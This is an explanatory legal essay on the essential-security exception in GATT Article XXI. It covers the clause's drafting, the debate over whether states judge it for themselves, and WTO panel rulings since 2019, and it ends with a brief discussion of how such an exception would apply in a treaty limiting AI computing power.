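# Essential-security exceptions in trade and export-control treaties, from GATT Article XXI to limits on AI computing power

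## What does Article XXI say, and what is it an exception to?

An essential-security exception is a treaty clause that lets a state act to protect its essential security interests even when the treaty would otherwise forbid the action. Many treaties have one, and the usual model is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement on trade in goods that the World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered since 1995. Governments and lawyers have argued for decades over who may judge whether a state needed to act, and what that state then owes the treaty partners harmed by its action. The same questions now apply to proposed agreements to control AI chips and computing power.

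### The bargain

Article XXI is an exception to the commitments exchanged under GATT. Twenty-three governments negotiated the treaty on the basis of "reciprocity and mutual advantage", a phrase quoted at the start of Hahn's *Vital Interests and the Law of GATT*. Each agreed to limit its freedom to protect its own producers in return for the same from the others. These market-access promises are called concessions, and they are usually ceilings on tariffs. For example, country A might promise never to charge more than 5 per cent on imported bicycles in return for country B's cap on its wine duty. Each enters its ceiling in a national schedule, which Article II makes part of the treaty. A may then charge 3 per cent on bicycles, but not 6.

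Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I, any advantage that a member grants to one country's product goes "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every other member. A's ceiling therefore also protects bicycle makers in C and D, even if those countries promised A nothing in that round of talks. The rule covers duties on exports as well as imports. The introduction to the WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, a booklet that reprints the text, calls the rule basic to the whole structure.

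Article XI stops countries from getting around a tariff ceiling by limiting quantities instead. If A could cap the number of bicycles it lets in, its 5 per cent ceiling would mean little. The article forbids all prohibitions and restrictions "other than duties, taxes or other charges", including quotas and licences, on both imports and exports. Suppose a country makes most of the world's supply of a chemical that electronics factories need, and it bars its firms from selling any to one neighbour. The ban breaks Article XI, although a tax on exports of the chemical would not. It also breaks Article XIII, which requires export restrictions to apply to all destinations alike. This example is close to what happened in 2019, when Japan restricted exports of certain chemicals crucial to South Korea's electronics industry and cited national security, as Pinchis-Paulsen (2019) recounts in *Trade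 Multilateralism and U.S. National Security*.

### The clause, part by part

Article XXI opens with "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", so the exceptions in its three paragraphs apply to every obligation in the treaty, including tariff ceilings and equal treatment.

Under paragraph (a), no member has to furnish information "the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". The paragraph has no list of protected subjects. A government could use it to keep the names of military suppliers out of a routine trade notification or, more awkwardly, to avoid explaining a measure that it defends under paragraph (b).

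Paragraph (b) does most of the work. It leaves a member free to do whatever "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and it then lists three circumstances:

- (i) action relating to fissionable materials (the fuel of reactors and nuclear weapons) or to the materials from which they come;
- (ii) action relating to traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war, and to traffic in other goods that is meant, "directly or indirectly", to supply armed forces;
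- (iii) action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The hard question is whether "it considers", in the opening words, also applies to the three items in the list. The phrase sits next to "necessary" and is not repeated in the items. On one reading, it therefore covers only necessity. The invoking state, meaning the state that relies on the exception, decides what is necessary, but the items are facts that an outsider can check, such as whether there is a war or whether the goods are going to an army. On the other reading, "it considers" applies to the whole sentence, including the list. The clause is then entirely self-judging, meaning that the invoking state alone decides whether it applies. The grammar allows both readings, and governments have defended both.

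Article XXI restricts when a member may act much more tightly than what it may do. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* cites the word "nothing" to argue that a member whose case falls within the list may raise tariffs or ban imports or exports, as it prefers. The text does not require it to choose the measure that does the least damage to others.

Paragraph (c) protects action that a member takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter for the maintenance of peace and security. If the Security Council orders members to stop trading with a country, a government that obeys does not break GATT. This paragraph also lacks the words "it considers", so it applies only if the duty exists, whatever the invoking state thinks.

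Article XXI does not mention notice, consultations or any consequence for a government that invokes it. Most other GATT provisions that let governments depart from their obligations do set procedural conditions. Under Article XIX, for example, a government that curbs a sudden surge of imports must give written notice and offer consultations, and if the talks fail, the affected states may suspend "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own.

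### The contrast with Article XX

The drafters worded Article XX, "General Exceptions", more tightly than Article XXI. It lists ten purposes for which a member may depart from the rules, including public morals, human and animal health, the products of prison labour and the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. Several items require that a measure be "necessary", without the words "it considers" before it, so a panel can decide for itself whether the measure is necessary.

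Article XX also has an opening paragraph that Article XXI lacks. It bars measures that amount to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or to disguised protection of home producers. If a government bans beef from one country because of a cattle disease but keeps buying it from another country with the same disease, the ban will fail this test even if its health purpose is real. If the government could rely on Article XXI instead, nobody could base that objection on its text.

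### How the drafters got there

The general and security exceptions began as a single article. In 1946–47, negotiators were drafting a charter for an International Trade Organization, which was never established, and GATT took much of its language from that charter. *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018), a post on a trade-law blog, reproduces the version drafted in New York. Its Article 37 listed war and "other emergency" among the general exceptions, under the same opening words about arbitrary discrimination, so a wartime embargo would have had to pass the discrimination test. By the time governments signed GATT on 30 October 1947, security had its own article, without the test. The negotiators may have dropped it because an embargo is meant to discriminate against an enemy.

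Pinchis-Paulsen identifies the United States as mainly responsible for the exception's design and placement. Her archival account follows an argument inside the US government, in which the departments responsible for the armed services pressed for a wider exception and a unilateral power to interpret it. With the Cold War beginning, they worried that the clause would be too narrow for what the country might need to do.

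At a meeting in Geneva on 24 July 1947, a US delegate explained that the draft aimed to provide for "real security interests" and, as far as possible, to stop countries from using the exception for "protection for maintaining industries under every conceivable circumstance". tralac, a trade-law research centre in South Africa, quotes the remark from GATT's Analytical Index. The remark is good evidence that the drafters meant the exception to have limits, but weaker evidence about who was to enforce them, because a delegate could want limits and still expect each government to apply them to itself.

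Disputes over Article XXI were rare for a long time. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) begins its survey of them with one from 1949 over US export measures. According to a confidential US memorandum of 1958, quoted by Pinchis-Paulsen, no state had yet invoked the exception on the ground of an emergency in international relations, although the decade had included the Berlin airlift, the Korean War and the closing of the Suez Canal. No WTO panel report formally interpreted Article XXI until 2019.

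### How a dispute runs, and where it now stops

That case, in which Ukraine complained of Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail, shows roughly how the procedure works and how long it takes. The dates are from the WTO panel report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). A complaint starts with a request for consultations, which Ukraine made on 14 September 2016. The two governments met on 10 November but did not settle the dispute. In February 2017 Ukraine asked for a panel, normally three people chosen to hear a single case, and the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, set one up on 21 March. Seventeen other members joined as third parties. The panel met the two sides in January and May 2018 and gave them its final report on 28 March 2019.

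The responding state can delay a panel by objecting to the first request, but at the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to drop it. On 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on additional US duties on Brazilian products, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil may make the request again.

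A panel report becomes binding only when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic, because only a consensus of all members can prevent it. The losing state must then bring its measure into line with the rules. If it does not, the winning state can ask for permission to withdraw concessions. The body adopted the Russian report on 26 April 2019, about two years and seven months after Ukraine's first request.

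Automatic adoption has one exception, which has turned out to be large. If either side appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body may not take up the panel report until the appeal is over. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats that needs three members to hear a case. Filling a seat takes consensus, so a single government can prevent it. The United States has done so for years, arguing that the tribunal overstepped its mandate. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear appeals. The EU (2026) dates the loss of guaranteed, binding two-stage review to 11 December 2019. All seven seats are now vacant, as Kanth (2026) reported in *WTO: Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage*.

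A government that loses before a panel can file an appeal that no one will hear, which leaves the panel's report unadopted indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. In September 2026, the director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, four of them from the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

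The US blockade of appointments to the WTO Appellate Body shows no sign of ending. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) recorded the hundredth refusal on 25 September 2026. The 102nd followed on 24 November, when Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, presented the proposal to start filling the seats. According to the WTO's summary, the United States repeated that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and referred to 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

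Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system no longer functions, and some figures support her. Members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Sixty-one members have also joined an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitration, and it has resolved two so far, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. This does little for security cases. The United States, whose export controls are among the most likely subjects of an Article XXI dispute, has not joined. A government that believes its security is at stake also seems the least likely to forgo an appeal when it loses nothing by filing one, which leaves the panel rulings on Article XXI since 2019 with less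 force than their reasoning might suggest.

### Why the clause matters for compute

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Chips are goods, so Article XI applies when a government refuses to let its firms sell them to a rival. The government will then probably need Article XXI as its defence, whether or not that defence succeeds. Renting out the same computing power remotely looks more like a service, but the WTO's agreement on services has a similarly worded exception. States negotiating a compute-control treaty, meaning an agreement that limits, tracks or sets conditions on access to AI chips or their use, would almost certainly want an essential-security exception in it too. GATT's exception developed around measures that a government can mostly undo, such as embargoes and tariffs, though exporters do not get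 their lost sales back. But a state that used a compute treaty's exception to train an AI system beyond an agreed limit would still have the trained system after the emergency ended.

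## Can a state be the sole judge of its own necessity?

Lawyers have proposed a third reading of "it considers", based on good faith, in addition to the two described above. The choice of reading determines how much a panel may require of the invoking state. For example, a government might ban cheese imports from a neighbour during a dispute over fishing grounds and call the dispute an "emergency in international relations".

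- On the fully self-judging reading, the government decides everything, including whether there is an emergency. The panel can only record that the government has relied on Article XXI.
- On the split reading, the government decides whether a cheese ban is necessary, but the panel decides whether a fishing quarrel amounts to an emergency.
- On the good-faith reading, the panel may also ask whether the government honestly believed that the ban would protect its security. A letter showing that the dairy lobby had asked for the same ban a year earlier would count against it.

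The United States argues that the exception is fully self-judging. Russia took the same position in its transit dispute with Ukraine and asked the panel to state only that Russia had invoked the exception, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills' note *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception*. The Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* reports that WTO panels have rejected this argument from both countries. The United States maintains its position and has asked the other WTO members to endorse it formally.

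### The words

The *First Written Submission of the United States of America* (2019) gives the fullest American account of the clause. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) filed it after China challenged US tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the president had imposed in March 2018 under a 1962 statute that covers imports found to threaten national security. USTR asked the panel to limit its report to one finding, that the United States had invoked Article XXI(b).

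A panel would therefore still sit and report, but it would have nothing to rule on. USTR's *Third Party Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2019), from a dispute between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, explains that panels make findings so that the membership can tell a government to bring an unlawful measure into line. It concludes that if the invoking state alone judges its measure, no panel can find the measure unlawful, and there is nothing to recommend.

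The argument for this is grammatical. "It" means the member that acts, and to consider something necessary is to regard it as necessary, so a measure qualifies if the member regards it that way, whatever anyone else thinks. The interests are also "its" interests, and USTR treats how essential they are as a political question that only the government concerned can answer. USTR adds that the French and Spanish texts support this reading because their verbs (*estimera* and *estime*) express a belief, not a fact open to debate.

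Critics accept most of this. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, whose lead author spent almost ten years as a lawyer at USTR, lets the invoking state define its security interest, choose its action and decide whether that action is necessary. Critics dispute whether the state can also decide for itself that one of the three listed circumstances applies: fissionable materials, military supply, and war or other emergency.

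USTR's best evidence is in the WTO's rules on disputes. For one type of complaint, they set special conditions that apply where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that the measure at issue breaks no obligation. Negotiators evidently knew how to require a second judgment when they wanted one, and Article XXI(b) has no such wording. The comparison is weaker because different people drafted the two provisions, nearly half a century apart.

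Another provision is less helpful to USTR. A member that wins a case may retaliate in a different area of trade "if that party considers" that retaliation in the same area would not work. When Ecuador relied on this provision against the European Communities in a dispute over bananas, the arbitrators reviewed its judgment anyway. USTR attributes this to the surrounding words, which oblige the winning party to follow certain principles. The distinction is fair, but it also means that "considers" does not always rule out review.

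USTR argues that because no "and" or "or" joins the three items in the list, each must attach separately to the opening words. Items (i) and (ii) begin with "relating to", which comes straight after "essential security interests" and so describes kinds of interest. Item (iii) begins with "taken", which must describe the action, since governments take actions, not interests. On this reading, the list guides a member in using its rights but leaves the judgment to the member.

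USTR then paraphrased item (iii) in a footnote in a way that weakens its case. The paraphrase puts the words about war and emergency before "which it considers", so that phrase does not govern them. On this wording, the member judges the action, but whether it acted in time of war or emergency is a question of fact. The matching paraphrases of items (i) and (ii) support USTR better because they place the subject matter within what the member considers. The grammar therefore favours the split reading for emergencies but is more evenly balanced for military supply.

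The United States has also argued that the opening words and the items form one relative clause, so that "it considers" applies to everything through the end of the sentence. This reading is also possible, but it gives little weight to the drafters' decision to set the circumstances apart as a numbered list.

### The list

If the invoking state also judges whether its action falls within the list, the list seems to have no effect. This is the strongest reply to USTR, and *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* bases it on an ordinary principle of treaty interpretation, that every term should have some effect. A government could hardly defend an import ban on reinforced concrete as action relating to fissionable materials, but on the fully self-judging reading it would only need to say that it considers the ban to be such action.

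USTR uses the same principle to argue the opposite, warning panels not to make the words "which it considers" useless. But those words still have an effect under the split reading, since it lets the state judge necessity. USTR's stronger answer is that the list guides states. A list can do that even if no court enforces it. A ministry's lawyers might tell their minister that a proposed tariff fits none of the three items, and the minister might drop it. Many international obligations work roughly this way.

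But USTR also contends that items (i) and (ii) do not limit a member to the kinds of security interests they describe. If so, it is hard to see what would change if the drafters had ended the sentence at "essential security interests". They wrote the rest in detail, even covering goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment, which would be odd if they meant it only as advice.

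### What the drafters wanted

The words "it considers" were added to the security exceptions late in the drafting. The US draft charter of September 1946 did not include them, and it allowed a member to take certain disputes over the exceptions to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for cases between states. Negotiators in London that autumn recorded that nobody had questioned the right of appeal.

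In June 1947 a State Department lawyer added "which it may deem necessary" to an internal draft. According to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, he meant only that each member could determine whether its measures were necessary. At the start of July, Harold Neff, who represented the armed services, proposed that a member should also judge whether its action related to a listed subject. This would have made the exception explicitly and fully self-judging, but most of the US delegation voted it down.

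On 14 July the delegation's legal adviser, Seymour Rubin, explained the difference between Neff's wording and the approved wording in a memorandum that USTR quotes at length. Neff's wording would place any justification beyond challenge, "however far-fetched", whereas the approved wording did not permit "this completely open escape from the Charter". Rubin's interpretation is very nearly the split reading, since within a listed field each member could decide for itself what action it needed, and nobody could object that the action had little to do with the problem.

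USTR has three answers. First, the memorandum was confidential and the other governments never saw it, so it is not evidence of what they agreed to. Second, the delegation rejected Neff's wording because it thought the words unnecessary, not because it wanted review. Third, the text later changed from action that a member "may consider" necessary to action that it "considers" necessary, which USTR regards as stronger.

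The point about secrecy is a good reason to be cautious about resting a treaty's meaning on Rubin. The change of verb proves little because, as *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* observes, "may consider" seems if anything the looser phrase. As for the delegation's motives, Rubin did expect the United States to be able to justify any security measure it had in mind as "relating to" a listed subject, but expecting to pass that test does not imply believing that there was no test.

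The documents that all the governments saw are more mixed. On 24 July 1947 the Dutch delegate said that "essential security interests" might be "a very big loophole", and asked whether a country could use it to protect its farmers so as to have food in an emergency. The US delegate replied that a member must determine for itself what its security interests are, but he described the limit in the emergency clause as one of time. The chairman then said he thought the only efficient guarantee against abuse would be "the atmosphere inside the ITO", the planned International Trade Organization.

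USTR relies more on what followed. The US delegate said that nobody could claim that a member acting under the exception was violating the charter, although a member that lost benefits could still seek redress. Australia had withheld its agreement until it received that assurance. In January 1948 five representatives on a sub-committee agreed with their chairman that such action could not be challenged under the charter's disputes chapter. These documents are the best evidence for the American position because other governments took part in the exchanges. But the delegates assumed that the action really came under the exception. They seem not to have asked who decides whether it does, which is the question in dispute.

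The charter's final text, which delegations signed in Havana in March 1948, comes closer to an answer. After a British amendment, it protected action that a member considers necessary for its essential security interests, "where such action" relates to the listed materials or "is taken in time of war or other emergency". The amendment put these conditions in a separate clause, so "it considers" does not govern them. But GATT, finished five months earlier, kept the older wording. The Havana text may have clarified what everyone already meant or changed it, so I would not put much weight on it either way.

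### Honest belief

The good-faith reading relies on the same verb as USTR's argument, "considers". A government that does not believe its own security case does not "consider" its measure necessary, so on a literal reading the exception does not cover it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports the same conclusion, because it requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Neither point depends on how much of the exception "it considers" governs. Someone could accept USTR's whole grammatical argument and still let a panel look for bad faith. The list of circumstances would then keep some force, since a government invoking the exception over a fishing dispute would have to honestly believe that the dispute was an emergency.

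A good-faith test will probably catch only careless or shameless governments, because bad faith is hard to prove. A panel can usually establish from newspapers whether two countries are at war, but it will find it much harder to establish what a cabinet believed. Paragraph (a) also lets a member withhold security information, which USTR cites as a sign that the article does not suit outside review. Motives are also mixed. A steel tariff may please a defence planner and a steel town equally, and this does not make the planner's reasons less sincere.

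The drafters left little guidance on this question. In early 1948 India's representative "expressed some doubt" about whether anyone could question the good faith of a member's security action, which suggests that the negotiators had not settled the matter.

### Two cases at the International Court

The ICJ has ruled on security clauses both with and without the words "it considers". *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) involved a clause without them, in the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court contrasted this wording with GATT's and held that necessity was not purely a matter for the party's own judgment, so the Court assessed it. The United States had criticised the same Nicaraguan policies for four years before imposing a trade embargo in May 1985. The Court saw no evidence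 that those policies had become a threat to essential security at that point, so it could not find the embargo necessary.

Defenders of self-judgment like this case because it implies that the missing words would have made a difference. They probably would have affected who judges necessity. But the 1956 clause didn't limit essential security to a list of circumstances, so the Court had no reason to consider who decides whether a listed circumstance exists.

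*Djibouti v. France* (2008) concerned a convention on mutual help in criminal investigations. Djibouti had asked for the French file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead in Djibouti in 1995. France refused under a clause that allowed a state to do so if it "considers" that handing over material is likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The Court accepted that the clause gave France very wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith.

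The Court then reviewed the refusal only lightly. It checked that the French investigating judge had authority to decide and had given a permitted kind of reason, namely that the file contained intelligence documents throughout. It did not ask whether disclosure would have done harm. France lost only on a separate article that required reasons for any refusal, because it gave none in its letter to Djibouti.

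In the ICJ's view, a state can judge its own interests and still have to answer to a court for how it judged them. The ruling does not bind WTO panels, and the convention was not a trade treaty, but the ruling counts against the claim that the word "considers" by itself ends a court's role.

### Practice before 1995

USTR also relies on what governments did once GATT was in force, especially in 1949. US export licensing rules at the time treated Czechoslovakia and other eastern European countries less favourably than members of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Czechoslovakia complained that this broke the most-favoured-nation rule. It argued that it had requested the licences for non-military purposes, and it objected to a wide reading of Article XXI. The head of its delegation, Zdeněk Augenthaler, warned that on such a reading "practically everything may be a possible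 element of war".

According to the WTO's summary of the file, the United States replied partly on the facts, saying that goods unlikely to have a military use needed no licence and that Czechoslovakia had not documented its complaint. A government that considered itself the sole judge of the exception would not have needed to argue either point.

The GATT Contracting Parties' *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949) records that the members took up the complaint in Annecy on 8 June 1949. Cuba's delegate held that Article XXI overrode the most-favoured-nation rule. Britain's delegate thought the American action seemed justified, since each country must have "the last resort" where its own security is concerned. He also urged the members to avoid any step that might undermine the agreement. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* includes this remark, but USTR leaves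 it out. Seventeen members then voted against Czechoslovakia, and no other member voted with it. India, Lebanon and Syria abstained, and Burma and Luxembourg were absent.

The members rejected the contention that the United States had failed to carry out its obligations. That is a ruling on the complaint, so it does not support USTR's reading of the vote as an agreement among the parties that Article XXI is self-judging and a finding that the American invocation was not justiciable. *The Conundrum* describes the vote as one against sending the matter to a panel, but the published wording goes further. The seventeen may have thought that Washington alone could judge, or that controls on strategic goods plainly fitted the list in 1949. They included the United States itself, as well as Belgium, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Norway, which were all receiving Marshall aid.

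Sweden tested the limits of the exception in 1975, when it imposed import quotas on certain footwear. It said that falling domestic production had become a critical threat to the emergency planning of its economic defence, and that security policy required a minimum capacity in vital industries. The argument had some logic, since a neutral country cut off by a war would still need footwear. But Sweden was not at war, and the quotas applied to imports from all countries.

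At a meeting of the GATT Council, many representatives objected to the quotas and doubted that the agreement justified them. They said that their own countries had high unemployment, that Sweden had given no detailed economic justification, and that the supposedly temporary quotas had no end date. Sweden ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in 1977. The criticism may have helped, but nearly two years had passed, and the sequence alone does not show why Sweden ended them.

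The delegates' doubts count against the fully self-judging reading, under which Sweden's word would have settled the legal question. Other episodes support that reading. In 1961 Ghana defended its boycott of Portuguese goods over the war in Angola by declaring each member "the sole judge" of what its security required, and nobody at the meeting contradicted it. By 1982, when Britain and its partners embargoed Argentina during the Falklands War, members disagreed openly. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* counts nine participants for self-judgment, including the European Communities, and ten governments against. Hungary was among the nine, but took the other side three years later over the US embargo on Nicaragua. These positions look more like responses to particular disputes than settled views of the law.

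Until recently, the exception was "rarely invoked and even more rarely adjudicated" (Gladysz, 2021, *The National Security Exception in WTO Law*). *Security Exception in WTO Law Entering a New Era* calls this a "culture of restraint". This record shows that governments can hold back without judicial oversight, much as the chairman had hoped in 1947, presumably because each could foresee the consequences if others followed its example.

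The scarcity of rulings on the security exception before 1995 is poor evidence that the law left each state to judge for itself, or that states agreed on what the exception meant. A single government could block a panel or the adoption of its report, so an affected state had little reason to bring a security case. The Soviet Union, the main target of Western export controls, was not a GATT member and could not bring a complaint.

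The veto only partly explains the delay, since members lost it in 1995 and no panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019. Governments on both sides may have preferred to leave the question unsettled, because a win for the invoking state would have encouraged every member to use the exception, and a loss might have led a powerful member to ignore the ruling.

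## What have WTO panels decided since 2019?

WTO panels have ruled on four sets of measures defended on essential-security grounds. Russia won outright, Saudi Arabia won on one measure and lost on another, and the United States lost twice. WTO members have adopted only the report in the Russian case.

| Dispute | Measure | Circumstance invoked | Finding | Legal fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (April 2019) | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail | Emergency in relations with Ukraine since 2014 | The exception covers every measure | Members adopted it on 26 April 2019 |
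| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights (June 2020) | Keeping a Qatari broadcaster from Saudi lawyers; not prosecuting a pirate channel | Emergency in relations with Qatar | The exception covers the first but not the second | Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020; the parties ended the dispute in 2022 |
| US – Steel and Aluminium Products (December 2022, four reports) | Extra tariffs of 25 and 10 per cent, with quotas for some countries | Emergency over excess capacity in the world's metal industries | No emergency | The United States appealed in January 2023; no adoption |
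| US – Origin Marking (December 2022) | A rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the mark "China" | Emergency over Hong Kong's loss of autonomy | No emergency | The United States appealed in January 2023; no adoption |

### How Russia won

In 2014 a new government in Kyiv chose economic ties with the European Union over membership of the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union led by Russia. In November that year Russia stopped certain animal and plant products from entering through Belarus. From January 2016 it stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan from entering Russia directly from Ukraine, so they had to go through Belarus with identification seals and registration cards. In July Russia extended the rule to traffic for the Kyrgyz Republic and barred many goods from transit altogether. The Kazakh and Kyrgyz governments could ask for exemptions, but Ukraine said that Russia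 had never granted one.

GATT Article V guarantees freedom of transit. According to the WTO report, Ukraine would have made out a case against all three measures if they had been taken in normal times, so the result depended on Article XXI.

Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once a member invoked the exception. The United States, a third party, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that the matter was non-justiciable because there were no legal criteria for judging how a state considers its own security. The panel rejected both arguments. The WTO's dispute rules set out special procedures for some provisions but none for Article XXI, so the ordinary procedure applied. The panel then adopted the split reading because the listed circumstances would otherwise have no effect. It concluded that invoking the exception was not "an incantation that shields a challenged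 measure from all scrutiny".

Panels usually look for a breach first and consider exceptions afterwards. The panel in Ukraine's case against Russia reversed the order, reasoning that war or a comparable emergency changes the facts against which a measure is judged. It therefore made no finding of breach and did not recommend that Russia change anything.

The panel next defined an emergency in international relations, partly from the other items on the list, which all concern weapons, armies or war. An emergency could be armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels do not qualify unless they also raise military interests or threaten public order. This definition fits the US delegate's 1947 example of American trade controls between 1939 and 1941, when Europe was at war and the United States was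 not.

Russia said little about the emergency it invoked. It referred to events in 2014 and then asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour suffers unrest, loses control of the border, sends refugees across it and imposes sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched the facts, the Russian representative cited a Ukrainian government report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel accepted this as a sufficient description. It relied on sanctions against Russia and two UN General Assembly resolutions as evidence of the situation's gravity, and read the later resolution, of December 2016, as recognising an armed conflict.

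That resolution also condemned Russia's occupation of Crimea, but the panel held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. A government can therefore invoke the security exception for an emergency it caused. This result is uncomfortable, but the alternative would require a panel of three trade experts to determine responsibility for a war.

The next condition was that the state acted "in time of" the emergency. Russia met it, because the emergency lasted from 2014 until at least the end of 2016 and Russia introduced all its measures in that period.

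Russia then had to identify an essential security interest. The panel defined such interests as those relating to a state's basic functions, namely protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each state may decide which interests qualify, but it must do so in good faith. It cannot, for example, label the protection of an industry a security interest to avoid its trade obligations.

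The further a state's emergency is from war, the more specifically the state must explain its security interests. A country citing instability two countries away would have to explain more than a country being shelled. Russia had not spelled out its interests at all, but the fighting was in a neighbouring country, and the panel found its account "minimally satisfactory".

The panel's last test was plausibility, which it also derived from good faith. The panel asked whether the measures were "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect the interests at stake. Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were punishment for its trade agreement with the EU, which took provisional effect on the same day as the first restrictions. The panel accepted that the agreement had triggered the restrictions but called this only a partial explanation,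 reasoning that Ukraine's turn towards the EU was closely connected to the events that led to the emergency.

Once the measures passed this test, Russia alone could judge whether they were necessary. The panel therefore did not ask whether a detour through Belarus improved security, or whether inspections at the Ukrainian border would have worked as well. Ukraine had proposed a stricter test, under which a panel would ask whether Russia could reasonably have concluded that its measures were necessary. The stricter test might have changed the result, since Russia had explained so little. Neither side appealed.

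### One emergency, two results

The Saudi case concerned sports broadcasts. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several other governments cut all relations with Qatar. WITA, a trade association in Washington, recounts that beIN, a Qatari company with exclusive regional rights to various sports, then found that a pirate service called beoutQ was using its broadcasts. beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to sue, and the Saudi authorities brought no criminal case.

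Qatar requested consultations with Saudi Arabia on 1 October 2018, according to USTR. It complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), whose Article 73 repeats the wording of Article XXI. The contents of the panel report, WTO's *Saudi Arabia* (2020), show that the panel returned to the usual order by dealing with the alleged breaches before the exception. Saudi Arabia had refused to interact with Qatar even in the proceedings and had asked the panel to make no findings.

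The panel then followed the same steps as the panel in the Russian case. It treated the severing of relations with Qatar as strong evidence of an emergency, although there was no war. Saudi Arabia said its security interest was protection from terrorism and extremism, which it accused Qatar of supporting. The newspaper Saudi Gazette reported that the panel acknowledged this aim.

The panel found that only one of the two measures passed the plausibility test. It let Saudi Arabia keep beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers because this fitted a wider policy of ending contact between Saudis and Qataris. But the police could have shut down a pirate channel without dealing with anyone from Qatar, and leaving it alone also harmed rights holders elsewhere, such as European football leagues, that had no part in the dispute. The panel saw no connection between this failure to act and protection from terrorism,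 and it told Saudi Arabia to comply with TRIPS.

A trade official quoted by the Iraqi broadcaster Alghadeer TV thought the ruling favored Qatar overall. The ruling never took effect because Saudi Arabia appealed it on 28 July 2020 (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020), when the WTO's Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals. The two governments later restored relations, and in April 2022 they told the WTO that they were ending the dispute.

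### Metal tariffs and a label

In the American cases, the panels stopped at an earlier step. In January 2018 the US Department of Commerce reported that imports of steel and aluminium threatened national security, which it defined to include the welfare of industries critical to the economy and government, beyond what defence required. American steel mills were running at less than 75 per cent of capacity and aluminium smelters at less than 45 per cent, and the administration wanted both above 80 per cent. President Trump imposed extra tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. He exempted some countries, gave others quotas and for a time charged Turkey 50 per cent on steel. In a memorandum on the findings, the defence secretary put the military's own needs at about 3 per cent of US production of each metal.

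China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey pursued their complaints until panels issued reports. They argued that the tariffs were really safeguards, which are import restrictions allowed under Article XIX, and so had to meet that article's conditions. The WTO's agreement on safeguards excludes measures that a member takes under other GATT provisions. WTO's *États-Unis* (2022), a French-language supplement to the report on Norway's complaint, contains the drafts of that clause. A June 1989 draft would have allowed safeguards only where GATT offered no specific remedy, but negotiators later dropped that condition.

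The panels accepted that the United States had acted under Article XXI, so they did not apply the safeguard rules. They treated whether it had met the conditions of Article XXI as a separate question. A state that presents a tariff as a security measure can therefore keep it outside the safeguard rules even if the security defence then fails.

The panels rejected the US security defence. They found that the tariffs exceeded the ceilings the United States had agreed to and that the exemptions treated trading partners unequally. For most of the proceedings, the United States declined to say which circumstance listed in Article XXI it relied on. It eventually acknowledged that the public evidence most naturally fit an emergency in international relations. The panels found that such an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that surplus steel did not meet that standard.

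The French and Spanish texts of GATT support part of this reasoning. They use *grave tension internationale* and *grave tensión internacional*, meaning serious international tension, where the English has "other emergency in international relations". An oversupply of metal causes tension between governments, but hardly the kind that belongs in the same category as war. However, the word "tension" also suggests a lower threshold than the panels set, so the texts do not settle how serious a situation must be to qualify.

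The United States did not base its defence on its military operations abroad, so the panels never had to consider whether those operations were connected to the tariffs. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a trade-law blog post written on the day of the 2019 ruling, had predicted that any such operation would probably count as an emergency but would be difficult to connect to the tariffs.

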